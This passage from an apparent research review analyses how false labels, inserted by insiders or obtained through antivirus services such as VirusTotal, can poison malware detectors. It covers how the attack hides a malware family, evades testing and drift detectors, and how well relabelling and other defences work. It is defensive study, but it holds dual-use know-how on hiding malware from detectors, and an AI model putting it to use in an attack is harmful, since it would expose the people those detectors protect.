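Joyce and colleagues treat manual labels as ground truth and describe their error rate as negligible, which seems to conflict with the 20% error rate in Aonzo and colleagues' game. The difference is probably due to effort, since the published reports contain detailed technical analyses, while the players spent about 90 seconds on each program. Bai and colleagues more cautiously call expert reports "traceable but fallible". They found, for example, that Kaspersky and IBM had put the same sample in different families, and they discarded four samples because they could not settle such conflicts.

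Experts can also correct antivirus engines on whether a file is malicious. The researchers reset the antivirus results for one spyware program in the game to show no detections, but all 28 experts who looked at those results still recognised it as malware. When five engines had wrongly flagged a harmless program, 23 of 28 experts correctly judged it harmless, compared with 20 of 61 novices. Removing analysts would therefore make the labels worse where antivirus engines fail.

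The manual pipeline is also harder for an attacker to access. To alter an internal label store, an attacker has to be an employee, recruit one, or break in. An outsider who can introduce false labels through antivirus verdicts needs none of this and will probably prefer that route. The manual pipeline is mainly attractive to someone who already has access and wants to hide one particular malware family, because a few authorised decisions may be enough to do that.

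None of these studies tested a human who deliberately mislabelled malware, and none reports a real case. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a deliberately false verdict can look like a mistake, and a company that discovered one might not publish it. In the closest experiment, Xiao and colleagues simulated a malicious labeller on small general-purpose datasets. Miller and colleagues released their code and 3% of their data, which researchers could use for a simple first test. They could simulate a reviewer who is accurate on everything except one family, then measure how much of that family the detector still catches.

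## False labels obtained through antivirus services and automated data feeds

An attacker outside a company can put false labels into the company's training data by submitting altered files to the services that supply the labels. Experiments on VirusTotal show that this can make harmless programs look malicious. The evidence for hiding malware this way is weaker, because it comes from small sets of antivirus engines and simulated data feeds. The attack is not label-only, because the attacker changes files, but it corrupts the training set in the same way. All the detectors in these experiments used static features, so the results are only indirect evidence about behavioural detectors.

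### How antivirus verdicts become training labels

Developers usually count how many of VirusTotal's 70 or so engines flag a file, and label it malicious if the count reaches a threshold. Miller and colleagues required four engines and Kaya and colleagues more than five, while Yang and colleagues describe a threshold of about ten as common. Files with few or no detections count as benign.

Several widely used public datasets depend on antivirus verdicts. EMBER, a collection of features from Windows files, takes its labels from VirusTotal. SOREL-20M combines several security sources to label its files, and BODMAS takes most of its family names from several antivirus vendors. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, and subscribers to its data feeds can later collect that file and its verdicts.

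False labels are possible because antivirus engines and trained detectors examine files differently. Engines still rely heavily on signatures, so a small change to a file can reverse their verdicts. A trained detector combines features from the whole file, and the same change hardly affects those features. The altered file therefore has nearly the same features as the original but the opposite label.

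The source of the benign samples also affects which false labels are possible. Lan and colleagues note that researchers often take benign Android apps from the Google Play Store and benign Windows programs from Chocolatey, a moderated software repository. In that case, VirusTotal supplies only the malicious samples. Altered malware that no engine detects would then be left out of the training set rather than labelled benign, but a harmless app with false detections could still be labelled as malware.

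### Harmless Android apps labelled malicious

Lan and colleagues altered benign Android apps so that antivirus engines would flag them, without adding any harmful behaviour. They sent 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, where an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each one. That is enough for a malicious label under any of the thresholds above. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps unpacked and rebuilt without the alteration, and no engine flagged any of them.

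They then simulated the effect on detectors to avoid polluting VirusTotal further. The alteration did not change the features these detectors use, so the first simulated attack was equivalent to flipping the labels of randomly chosen benign apps. A poisoning budget of 1% meant 328 false labels among about 32,900 training apps, or 2% of the benign apps. The table shows recall at two false positive rates (FPR).

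| Detector | FPR 1%: no poison | 1% poison | 20% poison | FPR 0.1%: no poison | 1% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 92.4% | 91.4% | 57.3% | 60.1% | 56.9% | 23.4% |
| Boosted trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 91.3% | 85.2% | 83.9% | 71.8% |
| Neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 46.7% | 54.9% | 43.3% | 7.9% |
| Random forest, call-sequence features | 85.8% | 85.0% | 80.5% | 60.0% | 56.4% | 40.8% |
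| Random forest, call-graph features | 88.4% | 88.5% | 81.6% | 67.8% | 66.0% | 56.2% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that 1% poisoning is enough to cause a denial of service, meaning a general failure of the detector. The table shows much less damage. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector lost more than two points of recall. At 0.1%, the neural network lost almost 12 points, but the standard deviation across the ten repetitions was 13.5 points. A rate of 0.1% allows only about four false alarms on the benign test apps, so a few unusual apps can change the threshold considerably.

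Lan and colleagues adjusted each detector's threshold to give a stated false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, the boosted trees and random forests lost at most seven points of recall even with 20% poisoning, when about 40% of the benign labels were false. The linear model and the neural network lost far more. The mild damage to the tree-based models agrees with theory. Flipping benign labels at a uniform rate raises an ideal detector's scores but keeps their order, and with the thresholds adjusted, only a changed order could reduce recall.

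Their second attack targeted a single app, TikTok. They added five slightly different copies of it to the training data, all labelled malicious, using a budget of 0.015%. At a false positive rate of 1%, four of the five detectors then flagged the real TikTok in every run, and the fifth, a neural network, flagged it in 80% of runs.

The attack was less reliable at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Five copies made the random forests flag TikTok in 80% to 90% of runs, but never worked against the boosted trees, which took 500 copies to flag it in every run. The linear model never flagged it, even with 1,000 copies. TikTok was the only target, and the copies were lists of features rather than working apps.

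A high operating threshold makes it harder to get a harmless app flagged but easier to hide malware. At the threshold of 0.983 used in earlier examples, an ideal learner flags a harmless app only if at least 98.3% of similar samples are labelled malicious, whereas false labels on about 2% of similar samples are enough to hide malware. The results for TikTok therefore can't be used to predict how many false labels would hide a malicious app.

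Lan and colleagues also tried a defence that checks each label against those of the most similar samples. With 100 copies of TikTok in the training data and a false positive rate of 1%, the attack still worked in at least 90% of runs. The copies resembled each other and had the same false label, so each made the others look correctly labelled.

### False labels in both directions on Windows

Yang and colleagues also tested attacks that make detectors miss malware. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless Windows programs as targets and made up to 100 altered copies of each. Thirteen antivirus engines running on the researchers' own machines supplied the labels, and a file counted as benign only if none flagged it. The team then trained eight detectors on data that included the copies and tested them on the original programs.

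| Copies per target | Budget per target | Malware classified as benign | Harmless programs classified as malicious | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 83.7% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 85.4% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 96.7% | 87.5% | 92.1% |

The average attack success rate reached 92.08% at the largest budget, 0.06% per target. Yang and colleagues attacked all 60 targets at once, so the copies made up 3.71% of the training set. The detectors' average F1 score on ordinary files fell only from 97.43% to 97.37%.

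These figures measure how well the attack hides one exact file after the attacker has supplied many mislabelled copies of it. Hiding a whole family would probably be harder, because other members may be correctly labelled in the training data and new members may look different. Yang and colleagues did not report whether the detectors also missed malware related to the targets. The stable F1 score suggests that the detectors did not miss much of it, but they could miss a small family without noticeably changing the score.

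The success rates also apply only once the attacker has obtained the false labels. Yang and colleagues could make malware pass as benign on a single antivirus engine in 91% of cases on average. If the engines' mistakes were independent, only about 28% of malware would get past all 13 engines. All 30 malware targets got past them, so either the engines tend to make the same mistakes or these targets were easier than most.

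On VirusTotal itself, the alterations raised the average number of engines that flagged the 30 harmless programs from 0 to 25.9, far above the usual thresholds for a malicious label. For the 30 malicious programs, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, which would still give them a malicious label. The test confirms that outsiders can get harmless programs labelled malicious, but only suggests that they might do the reverse. Yang and colleagues estimate that evading about 70 engines would still require only small changes to each file, but this is little evidence of whether the attack would succeed.

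Six existing defences reduced the attack's success only slightly. The strongest filtered out training samples according to their loss, and the average success rate was still 82.14%, although the results listed for the eight detectors average 82.9%. This filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, which could have included every altered copy, since the copies made up less than 4%. But the attack had reached a similar success rate with only 25 to 50 copies per target, so the filter may have removed at least half of the copies and still failed.

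Yang and colleagues suggest limiting how many near-identical files can enter the training set. This limit would restrict an attack that depends on many copies, but they did not test the defence.

The effect on a behavioural detector depends largely on whether the altered copies still run. Yang and colleagues did not require them to run, because their detectors never executed the files. A copy that runs normally would leave almost the same trace as the original, so training would associate the false label with the malware's real behaviour, whereas a copy that crashes at start-up would leave a nearly empty trace from which the detector could learn little about the original program. Lan and colleagues produced altered apps that could still be installed, but they warn that any app that checks itself for tampering might behave differently.

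### Mislabelled malware in automated feeds

Companies can also label incoming files with their own models and retrain on the results. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) simulated an attack on such a system with 12,500 Windows files and a LightGBM detector. The attacker used a substitute model to find altered malware that passed as benign, and the researchers then added it to the training data with benign labels.

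| Training data | Recall | False positive rate | AUC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 94.7% | 3.2% | 99.22% | 0.597 |
| Lightly altered malware, 2.85% of the data | 86.0% | 0.9% | 99.18% | 0.794 |
| Heavily altered malware, 6.73% of the data | 93.1% | 2.0% | 99.22% | 0.700 |

The lightly altered malware reduced recall by almost nine points, but the false positive rate also fell and AUC barely changed. At least part of the lost recall therefore came from the higher threshold, and lowering it might allow the detector to catch some of the missed malware. Comparing recall at the same false positive rate would show how much of the loss came from the threshold, but Dolejš and colleagues do not report that comparison.

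Mislabelled malware can raise the threshold by itself. The pipeline aimed for a false positive rate of 0.5%. If the original training data had equal numbers of malicious and benign files, 2.85% poison would mean that about 5.5% of the files labelled benign were really malware. If developers set the threshold using these labels, correctly detecting one in eleven of the mislabelled files would use up the whole false positive allowance.

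The most damaging attack may have been close to ordinary label flipping. The substitute model classified 32.6% of the lightly altered malware as benign, but the alterations had changed its classification of only 2.9%. Much of the poisoned data may therefore have been malware that the model would have classified as benign without the alterations. When Dolejš and colleagues gave the altered files correct labels, the detector's performance stayed stable, so the false labels caused the damage.

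One filter combined three models, each trained on a different group of static features, and rejected a file unless all three agreed on its label. In tests, it stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered samples and kept 84.5% of the clean data.

The 95.6% figure applies to the alterations that lowered the detector's recall by less than two points. Dolejš and colleagues say that the filter also detects the more damaging light alterations well, but give no percentage. Rejecting 15.5% of clean files could also harm training, because the files on which models disagree may include the new malware that a detector most needs to learn from. A company could send these files to analysts, but that would add to their workload.

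The harm from an automated feed also depends on how often it mislabels altered files. In the experiment by Košťál and Jureček described earlier, adding altered files improved detection when few enough had false labels, so a feed that labels most altered files correctly can make the detector stronger.

In Košťál and Jureček's second dataset, built from 14 types of malware such as trojans and spyware, 72.9% of the altered files escaped detection even before poisoning, so poisoning could worsen detection less than in the first dataset. The first dataset is organised by malware family and the second by type, but the researchers did not try to hide one family or type in either experiment. They measured a single evasion rate across all the altered files in each dataset.

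### Reported incidents

The main reported incidents involve false or doubtful malicious labels, not malware labelled benign. None of the reports shows that these labels caused a machine-learning detector to fail.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that many samples had reached a virus-sharing platform within a short time, and that someone had used a tool to generate many variants of one file. Some variants did not run but were still classified as ransomware.

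The malicious labels on the broken variants are arguably false, since a program that cannot run does no harm. A behavioural detector trained on such files could learn to flag harmless programs that crash at start-up.

MITRE classifies the case as a real incident by an unknown actor, but lists no references and names no detector trained on the files. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, has almost the same description and credits the same McAfee team, so it does not independently confirm the case. The unusual uploads plausibly happened, but the motive and any effect on a trained model are unknown.

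Better-documented tests show how a false "malicious" label can spread between antivirus companies. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) describes an experiment that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab publicised in 2010. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky's software detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies were flagging the files.

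Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity that it had run a similar test by sending two slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all the products did a week later, although Dr.Web had never flagged them. These are the companies' own accounts, but the companies agree that some vendors copied others' verdicts.

This copying makes the number of detections a less reliable guide to a file's true label. Fourteen detections would pass all the thresholds mentioned above, even if 13 of the engines had copied the first. Copying probably also makes malware harder to hide, because one company's correct detection can spread to the others.

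In August 2015, Reuters published a more serious allegation in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015). Two former Kaspersky Lab employees accused the company of tricking competitors' products into classifying harmless files as malicious. They said the campaign had begun more than a decade earlier and had targeted Microsoft, AVG and Avast, among others. Some of these products had allegedly deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers.

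Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that it had "never conducted any secret campaign to trick competitors into generating false positives". Its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), also called the allegations false in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*. Dr.Web's chief executive, Boris Sharov, doubted that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked its competitors and questioned the timing of the accusations.

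ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* reports that AVG, Microsoft and others had previously noticed a campaign to create false positives but had not named anyone responsible. The campaign's existence is therefore better supported than Kaspersky Lab's alleged role in it, which the company denies and which rests on claims by anonymous former employees.

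## What happens after the poisoned model is deployed and frozen

Once the poisoned detector is in use, the attack keeps working even if the attacker loses all access. The detector calculates a program's score from the program's trace and the model's parameters, which training fitted to the false labels. The company can therefore dismiss the dishonest analyst and correct every stored label without changing the frozen model. The attacker runs ordinary malware of the chosen kind, and the detector passes it until the developers replace the model.

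In the deployment Kaya and colleagues describe, vendors install the model on each protected machine, so every copy has the same blind spot. Individual malware files usually stop working within days, so the attacker benefits only if later files in the family behave like the mislabelled ones. Malware's behaviour tends to change more slowly than its static features, which may keep the model's false association useful to the attacker for longer.

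The same malware can leave different traces on different computers, so the poisoned detector may still catch it on some of them. Suppose the detector has a 2% chance of catching the hidden family on each machine, independently of the others. Malware that reaches 100 machines then has an 87% chance of raising at least one alarm, while malware sent to three chosen victims has a 6% chance. The attack therefore suits a small, targeted campaign better than a mass infection.

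### How testing can miss the hidden family

Developers often split one labelled collection into a training set and a test set. If the attacker flips labels before the split, both sets contain the same kind of false labels.

If a test set contains 2,000 malicious traces, and all 40 from the flipped family are relabelled benign, a poisoned detector that misses only those 40 has a true miss rate of 2%. But its measured miss rate is zero, because it catches all 1,960 traces still labelled malicious and its 40 misses count as correct benign verdicts.

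The same test penalises a detector that works properly. Suppose the test set also has 2,000 benign traces, and neither detector flags any of them:

| | Poisoned detector | Clean detector |
|---|---|---|
| Missed malware, flipped test labels | 0 of 1,960 | 0 of 1,960 |
| False alarms, flipped test labels | 0 of 2,040 | 40 of 2,040 (2.0%) |
| Missed malware, independent test labels | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) | 0 of 2,000 |
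| False alarms, independent test labels | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |

Developers who trusted the flipped labels would choose the poisoned detector. Independent labels would require different analysts to judge the test programs without seeing the stored verdicts. Even then, a 2% loss of recall might not look suspicious until someone broke the results down by malware family. The 2019 study *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* found performance differences of up to 20% on medically important subgroups, which overall recall or AUC can hide.

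In image experiments, Cook and Klawa (2025, *The Achilles' Heel of AI*) put the same systematic errors into the training and validation labels, and measured accuracy stayed high with up to 25% of the labels wrong. Random errors would not have this effect, because a model can't learn to predict them.

Errors in test labels can also change which model looks best, even without an attack. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a smaller model would outperform a larger one on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%.

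Malware researchers often discard samples that antivirus engines disagree on, and this could remove a hidden family from the test altogether. In Kaya and colleagues' endpoint test set, 27.7% of samples were borderline, meaning one to 19 engines flagged them. Leaving these out raised one detector's recall from 49.5% to 66.9%.

### Ordinary misses on real machines

Kaya and colleagues tested behavioural detectors on about a million traces from 900 malicious and 25,000 benign Windows programs. An antivirus vendor recorded the traces on customers' computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The vendor's earlier checks had been inconclusive for all of these programs.

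At a false positive rate of 1%, detectors trained and tested in a sandbox caught about 95% of malware. On endpoint traces, the best sandbox-trained detectors caught about 17%, and the best endpoint-trained detector caught 49.5%. Improved training methods raised these figures to only about 22% and 52%.

Harder samples explain much of the gap between sandbox and endpoint performance. When the researchers gave the sandbox test set the same mix of malware families as the endpoint set, recall fell from 93.2% to 63.2%. Sandbox-trained detectors had also learned misleading patterns. For example, in the sandbox, very short traces usually came from malware, probably because it had detected the sandbox and stopped, but this pattern didn't hold on users' machines.

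Misses from a poisoned family are hard to notice among so many ordinary ones. Kaya and colleagues' endpoint test set had about 400 malicious samples, so a family making up 2% of them would have eight samples. The table shows what happens if a detector that used to catch this family as often as other malware stops catching it.

| Recall before the attack | Recall lost | Typical random variation in measured recall | Chance that a clean detector misses all eight |
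|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.9 points | 1.1 points | less than one in a billion |
| 49.5% | 1.0 point | 2.5 points | 0.4% |
| 17% | 0.3 points | 1.9 points | 23% |

The last column assumes that misses are independent. Members of one family resemble each other, so a clean detector would miss all eight more often than the column shows. Eight misses out of eight would be strong evidence of a fault in a sandbox test, but on real machines a weak detector could easily produce the same result without an attack.

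Kaya and colleagues also estimated label noise by comparing their training labels with more recent antivirus verdicts. The two matched for 98% of sandbox samples and 97% of endpoint samples, and the researchers concluded that noise had little effect. That conclusion looks too strong for the endpoint set. Only about 500 of its roughly 17,000 training samples were malware, and a 3% disagreement also amounts to about 500 samples. The researchers also found labels from the time for only about 24% of the endpoint samples. If the others already had more recent labels, all the disagreement falls within that 24%, and about one in eight of the older labels must have changed.

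One of their cases resembles an attack on a single group, but in the opposite direction. Antivirus verdicts labelled six of 19 training samples from Roblox, a games company, as malicious. The endpoint-trained detector then gave Roblox programs in the test set an average score of 40%, compared with roughly 15% for benign traces overall. An ideal learner that could distinguish Roblox programs from all others would have given them about 32%, the share of Roblox training samples labelled malicious. This fits the prediction that a behavioural detector can learn false labels on a small group of programs, but it doesn't prove that the labels caused the high scores.

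### Freezing and retraining

A frozen detector can't learn from new false labels, but it still carries the effects of those it was trained on. Developers may have little reason to replace it soon. *EMBER2024* (2025) found that static detectors were still accurate on files that appeared up to 12 weeks after their training data ended. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a static detector on three months of data, and its AUC stayed above 99.8% for the next eleven months.

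Its threshold became outdated faster. Canale had set it for a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the actual rate reached 0.35% and 0.62% in two of those months. For Android malware, *LAMDA* (2025) found that static detectors' F1 scores declined over the years while false positives stayed low. Developers might therefore replace a poisoned model because its performance has declined with age, without discovering the attack.

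*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes two common ways to update a detector. In a cold start, developers discard the old model and train a new one on all the data. This removes the false association only if they have corrected the flipped labels. In a warm start, they continue training the old model on newly labelled data, so the false association can remain unless the new data contradicts it.

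Adding correct labels to the old data can be very slow. In the earlier 200-trace example, 120 traces have false labels and 80 have correct ones. For an ideal learner, the number of changes needed before the detector catches the family again would be:

| Repair before a cold start | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.983 |
|---|---|---|
| Add new, correctly labelled traces | 40 | 6,859 |
| Remove false labels | 40 | 119 |
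| Correct false labels | 20 | 117 |

Saul and colleagues retrained a static detector every month with correct labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files. Average recall rose from 93.6% to 95.8%, so this is a sensible way to keep up with new malware. But the method added only about 66 labels a month. If one file in a hundred came from the hidden family, collecting 40 correct labels for that family would take about five years. To repair the detector sooner, developers would have to find the old false labels.

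Defenders may not need to find every flipped label. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, swapped half the labels between two classes of photographs, then retrained without the false labels they had identified. Accuracy on those classes improved steadily as they identified more. With a backdoor, retraining did not help until they had identified at least 80% of the altered photographs. The table above suggests that a malware detector with a high threshold would also need a nearly complete clean-up, even though the attack changed only labels.

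Retraining also gives an attacker another chance to introduce false labels, and some systems could introduce them on their own. *ADAPT* (2025) updates malware detectors using their own predictions as labels. It warns that poisoning could reinforce wrong predictions and let missed malware stay undetected, but does not test this. A poisoned detector in such a system could label each new member of the hidden family benign and then train on that label.

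### Whether drift detectors would notice

A drift detector looks for samples unlike the training data so that analysts can check them and developers can retrain on them. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied attacks on two such tools, CADE and Transcendent, using static features of Windows and Android programs. In most tests, analysts examined the 500 most unusual samples, about 8% of one month's Windows files. Malware escaped detection only if the classifier labelled it benign and it was not among those 500.

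The attacker in this study, who could not change labels, added a trigger to harmless programs. The defender correctly labelled these programs benign and used them for retraining. The attacker later added the same trigger to malware. Adding more poisoned samples sometimes made the attack less successful. CADE uses an autoencoder to compress each program into a few numbers and treats programs far from the centres of both classes as unusual. As the number of similar poisoned samples grew, a small autoencoder had to spread them out to tell them apart, which pushed malware with the trigger away from the benign centre. For one type of trigger, increasing the poisoned samples from 100 to 1,000 raised that distance from 1.15 to 2.33. A larger autoencoder didn't show this pattern on the Windows data.

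The effect of the poisoning on the classifier is less clear. With the largest changes to Windows malware, the trigger already caused an unpoisoned classifier to misclassify the malware in 95.6% to 100% of cases. After training on 1,000 poisoned samples, the range was 91.3% to 100%, so the trigger alone accounted for nearly all of the misclassifications.

Flipping a family's labels might get past a drift detector more easily, because new members resemble traces already in the training data. Training on benign labels should also move them closer to the benign class. But if the attacker flips only some of the labels, the family may fall near the class boundary, where Transcendent is more likely to select it for review. Yang, Lie and Papernot did not test label flipping, so both predictions remain untested.

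Behavioural traces pose another problem because so many of them look unusual. Kaya and colleagues set a different drift detector to reject 10% of ordinary sandbox traces, but on traces from users' machines it rejected 53% of the malicious ones and 39% of the benign ones. Analysts could not check that many, so a hidden family might go unexamined even if the detector flagged it.

### What other layers would still catch

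Blocklists and signatures can stop known malware even when the behavioural detector misses it. Kaya and colleagues give the example of a system whose static checks catch 95% of malware and whose behavioural checks catch 80% of the rest, for a total of 99%. If the behavioural detector missed one family completely, the system would still catch 95% of that family, but infections from it would be five times as common. An attacker who chose a family that the static checks also miss would get much more malware through.

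A second detector can also catch malware that the poisoned model misses. In the fynloski case described earlier, the static model missed the sample without having been attacked, but Saul and colleagues' behavioural rules caught it because it shared behaviour with three older families.

This protection is weaker if both detectors depend on the same labels. Saul and colleagues kept a rule only if it matched no benign program in the training data, which left 8,648 of 13,998 rules. One malware sample mislabelled as benign would therefore remove every rule that matched it, including rules that detect other families with the same behaviour. The filter keeps false alarms low when the labels are right, but it makes the rules far more sensitive to a false benign label than a model that averages over many samples.

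Security teams may also notice what the malware does next, such as using a stolen account or copying large amounts of data. Canale tested this kind of detection on simulated logs from a large company. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, tuned rules found 52% of attacks, and a method that combined evidence from linked accounts and devices found 71%. On types of attack that Canale wrote after tuning the rules, the rules found only 22% of attacks overall, and the combined method found 30%. Canale describes the simulation as favourable to detection, so a company shouldn't count on this kind of detection to catch what a poisoned detector misses.

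Victims will usually notice ransomware, which has to demand payment, whereas spyware can stay hidden for months. Once responders have a sample, they can block that file or write a signature without waiting for a new model. The frozen detector will still pass new variants that the signature doesn't match. But the incident gives the company an independent reason to question the benign labels on similar programs before it retrains.

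## How well defences find flipped labels or limit their effect

Most defences against label flipping rely on the correct labels that remain on similar samples, and they can work well while those labels are in the majority. An attacker who flips most of one family's labels removes that majority, and some defences then spread the false labels to more samples. None of the experiments described here used records of running malware or tried to protect a single family, so conclusions drawn from them about behavioural detectors are partly inference.

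### Relabelling samples to match their neighbours

Label sanitisation finds suspicious labels and corrects or removes them before training. Paudice and colleagues proposed a simple version along with their greedy attack. For each training sample, the method finds the k most similar samples and their most common label. If that label's share reaches a cut-off between 50% and 100%, the method gives the sample that label. Developers can repeat the process until no more labels change.

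Paudice and colleagues expected damaging flips to lie far from the boundary between the classes, where a false label differs from those of nearby samples. They tested the relabelling method on sets of 100 training samples with a cut-off of 50%. With 20% of the labels flipped, relabelling kept a linear classifier's error close to normal on breast cancer diagnoses and spam, and only slightly above normal on handwritten digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels where the classes overlap.

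The method behaves very differently on a family whose members resemble each other. Take the earlier family of 200 nearly identical malicious traces, and suppose that each trace's 25 nearest neighbours are a random draw from the family. One round of relabelling with a 50% cut-off would have roughly these effects:

| False labels before | Chance that a trace's neighbours are mostly labelled benign | False labels after |
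|---|---|---|
| 4 | almost 0% | 0 |
| 60 | 2% | 3 or 4 |
| 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 120 | 85% | 170 |

Below half, relabelling repairs most of the damage. Above half, it changes the remaining correct labels to benign and nearly completes the attack.

Relabelling could still help a detector with a high operating threshold. At the threshold of 0.983 used earlier, an ideal learner misses the family after four flips. With relabelling, the attacker would need about 60. An attacker who can flip 120 labels would succeed with or without relabelling.

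Traces of the same file share a label, so developers would also have to ignore neighbours that come from the same file.

In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) flipped 40% of the labels on film reviews, choosing reviews that strongly influenced a classifier. Relabelling reduced the accuracy of a support vector machine trained on this data from 85.8% to 70.6%.

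### Correcting labels with clean Android data

In *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems*, Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2020) compared neighbour relabelling with two methods of their own. They used static features of Android apps, namely permissions, API calls and intents (messages between app components). Their attack sorted the apps into two clusters and flipped the label of every app that fitted its cluster badly. It flipped labels in both directions and did not target any malware family.

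LSD and CSD both start from validation data with correct labels. LSD trains three models on this data and uses each to predict a label for every training app. The final label is decided by a vote among the three predictions and the stored label. CSD trains a neural network on the clean data and uses it to predict the training labels. It then adds an app to the clean set only if this barely changes four measures of how well labels and clusters agree.

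The table shows the share of malware missed on Drebin, a widely used Android dataset, with all features included.

| Features | No defence | Neighbour relabelling | LSD | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 10.7% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| API calls | 16.6% | 10.8% | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| Intents | 49.2% | 39.1% | 10.2% | 2.0% |

CSD's average accuracy was about 95% on Drebin and about 98% on two other Android datasets, compared with 77% to 80% for neighbour relabelling. (Taheri and colleagues also report AUC, but their formula averages precision and the true negative rate, so those values aren't comparable with other studies.)

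The clean data probably explains much of this advantage. It made up 20% of each dataset, compared with 60% for the training data. A company with that many trusted labels could train a detector on them alone, but Taheri and colleagues did not compare against one. Neighbour relabelling needs trusted data only to choose its settings.

Clean data can help correct a family's labels when most of them have been flipped, but only if it includes samples from that family. If trusted analysts have labelled even a few of the family's members, a model trained on their labels may recognise the rest. If the family is new, the model has no such examples and has to rely on the family's resemblance to other malware.

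### Looking for false labels with features that never saw them

Dey and Islam studied how much these tests depend on the features used to measure similarity. They used FLIP, the label-only backdoor described earlier, to flip 1,500 labels on 50,000 photographs. They gave each photograph a suspicion score, the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label, and repeated this with features from several models. The results below are for an attack meant to get dogs classified as cats. AUC is the chance that a flipped label scores higher than a correct one.

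| Source of the features | AUC |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Same design as the first model, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

An encoder turns each image into a feature vector. Learning to fit the false labels had moved mislabelled dogs closer to the cats in the first model's features, so they no longer looked out of place. The last row is a control, since a defender who had the correct labels wouldn't need to search for false ones.

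Scoring each photograph by the poisoned model's training loss worked better than using its features, with an AUC of 0.757. But finding 90% of the flipped labels this way would have meant deleting 29,393 correctly labelled photographs. In the earlier Windows experiments, filtering by loss also did little to stop mislabelled copies of malware.

A second test compared each photograph with the average features of every class, after discarding the 20% of each class furthest from its average. The score measures how much better another class fits the photograph than its labelled class does. Dey and Islam deleted the most suspicious photographs and retrained the model. They compared the result with SPECTRE, an existing defence that searches a poisoned model's features for unusual groups of samples.

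| Attack | Defence | Photographs deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer | Class averages, DINOv2 features | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats | Class averages, DINOv2 features | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

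Even a model trained on correct labels mistakes 6.1% of the triggered dogs for cats, so the attack still accounts for about 18 percentage points of the last result. Running the encoder took 8% as long as training the model.

Better detection scores did not always give safer models. On the dog photographs, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUC than the class-average test (0.959 against 0.951). But after each method was used to delete the same number of photographs, the attack success rate was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the class-average test. AUC depends on the whole ranking, but only the top-ranked photographs are deleted. The area under the precision–recall curve gives the top more weight, and it correctly ranked the class-average test higher (0.727 against 0.353). It ranked some defences in the wrong order when the differences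 were smaller, so Dey and Islam recommend judging a defence by the retrained model.

The class-average test was also easy to evade. When an attacker who knew the test chose flips that scored low on it, the test found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour test found 58.5%. The neighbour test was much harder to evade, because only 5 flips stayed below the allowed score, compared with 579 for the class-average test.

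Evasion made the backdoor much less effective, though. After the defender deleted 5% of the data, these attacks succeeded in 14% to 24% of cases. Without the deletion, their success rates would have been only four or five percentage points higher, still far below the original 94.7%. Dey and Islam's attacker could choose which labels to flip but did not recalculate the rest of the attack, so a more capable attacker might keep the backdoor more effective.

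### Whether this would work on a malware family or on traces

Even with label-free features, a neighbour test fails when most of a family's labels are flipped. FLIP changed only about 28% of the dog labels, so most dogs near a mislabelled one were still labelled correctly. But in the 200-trace family with 120 flips, about 60% of a correctly labelled trace's neighbours would have a different label, compared with only 40% for a falsely labelled trace, so the test would rank the correct labels as more suspicious. Better features would group the family more tightly and make this error more consistent.

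Comparing traces with class averages might work better here, because 120 extra traces would hardly move the average of 10,000 benign ones. The family would stand out if it behaved more like average malware than average benign software. That is far from certain, since malware families differ widely. Dey and Islam did not test this kind of attack.

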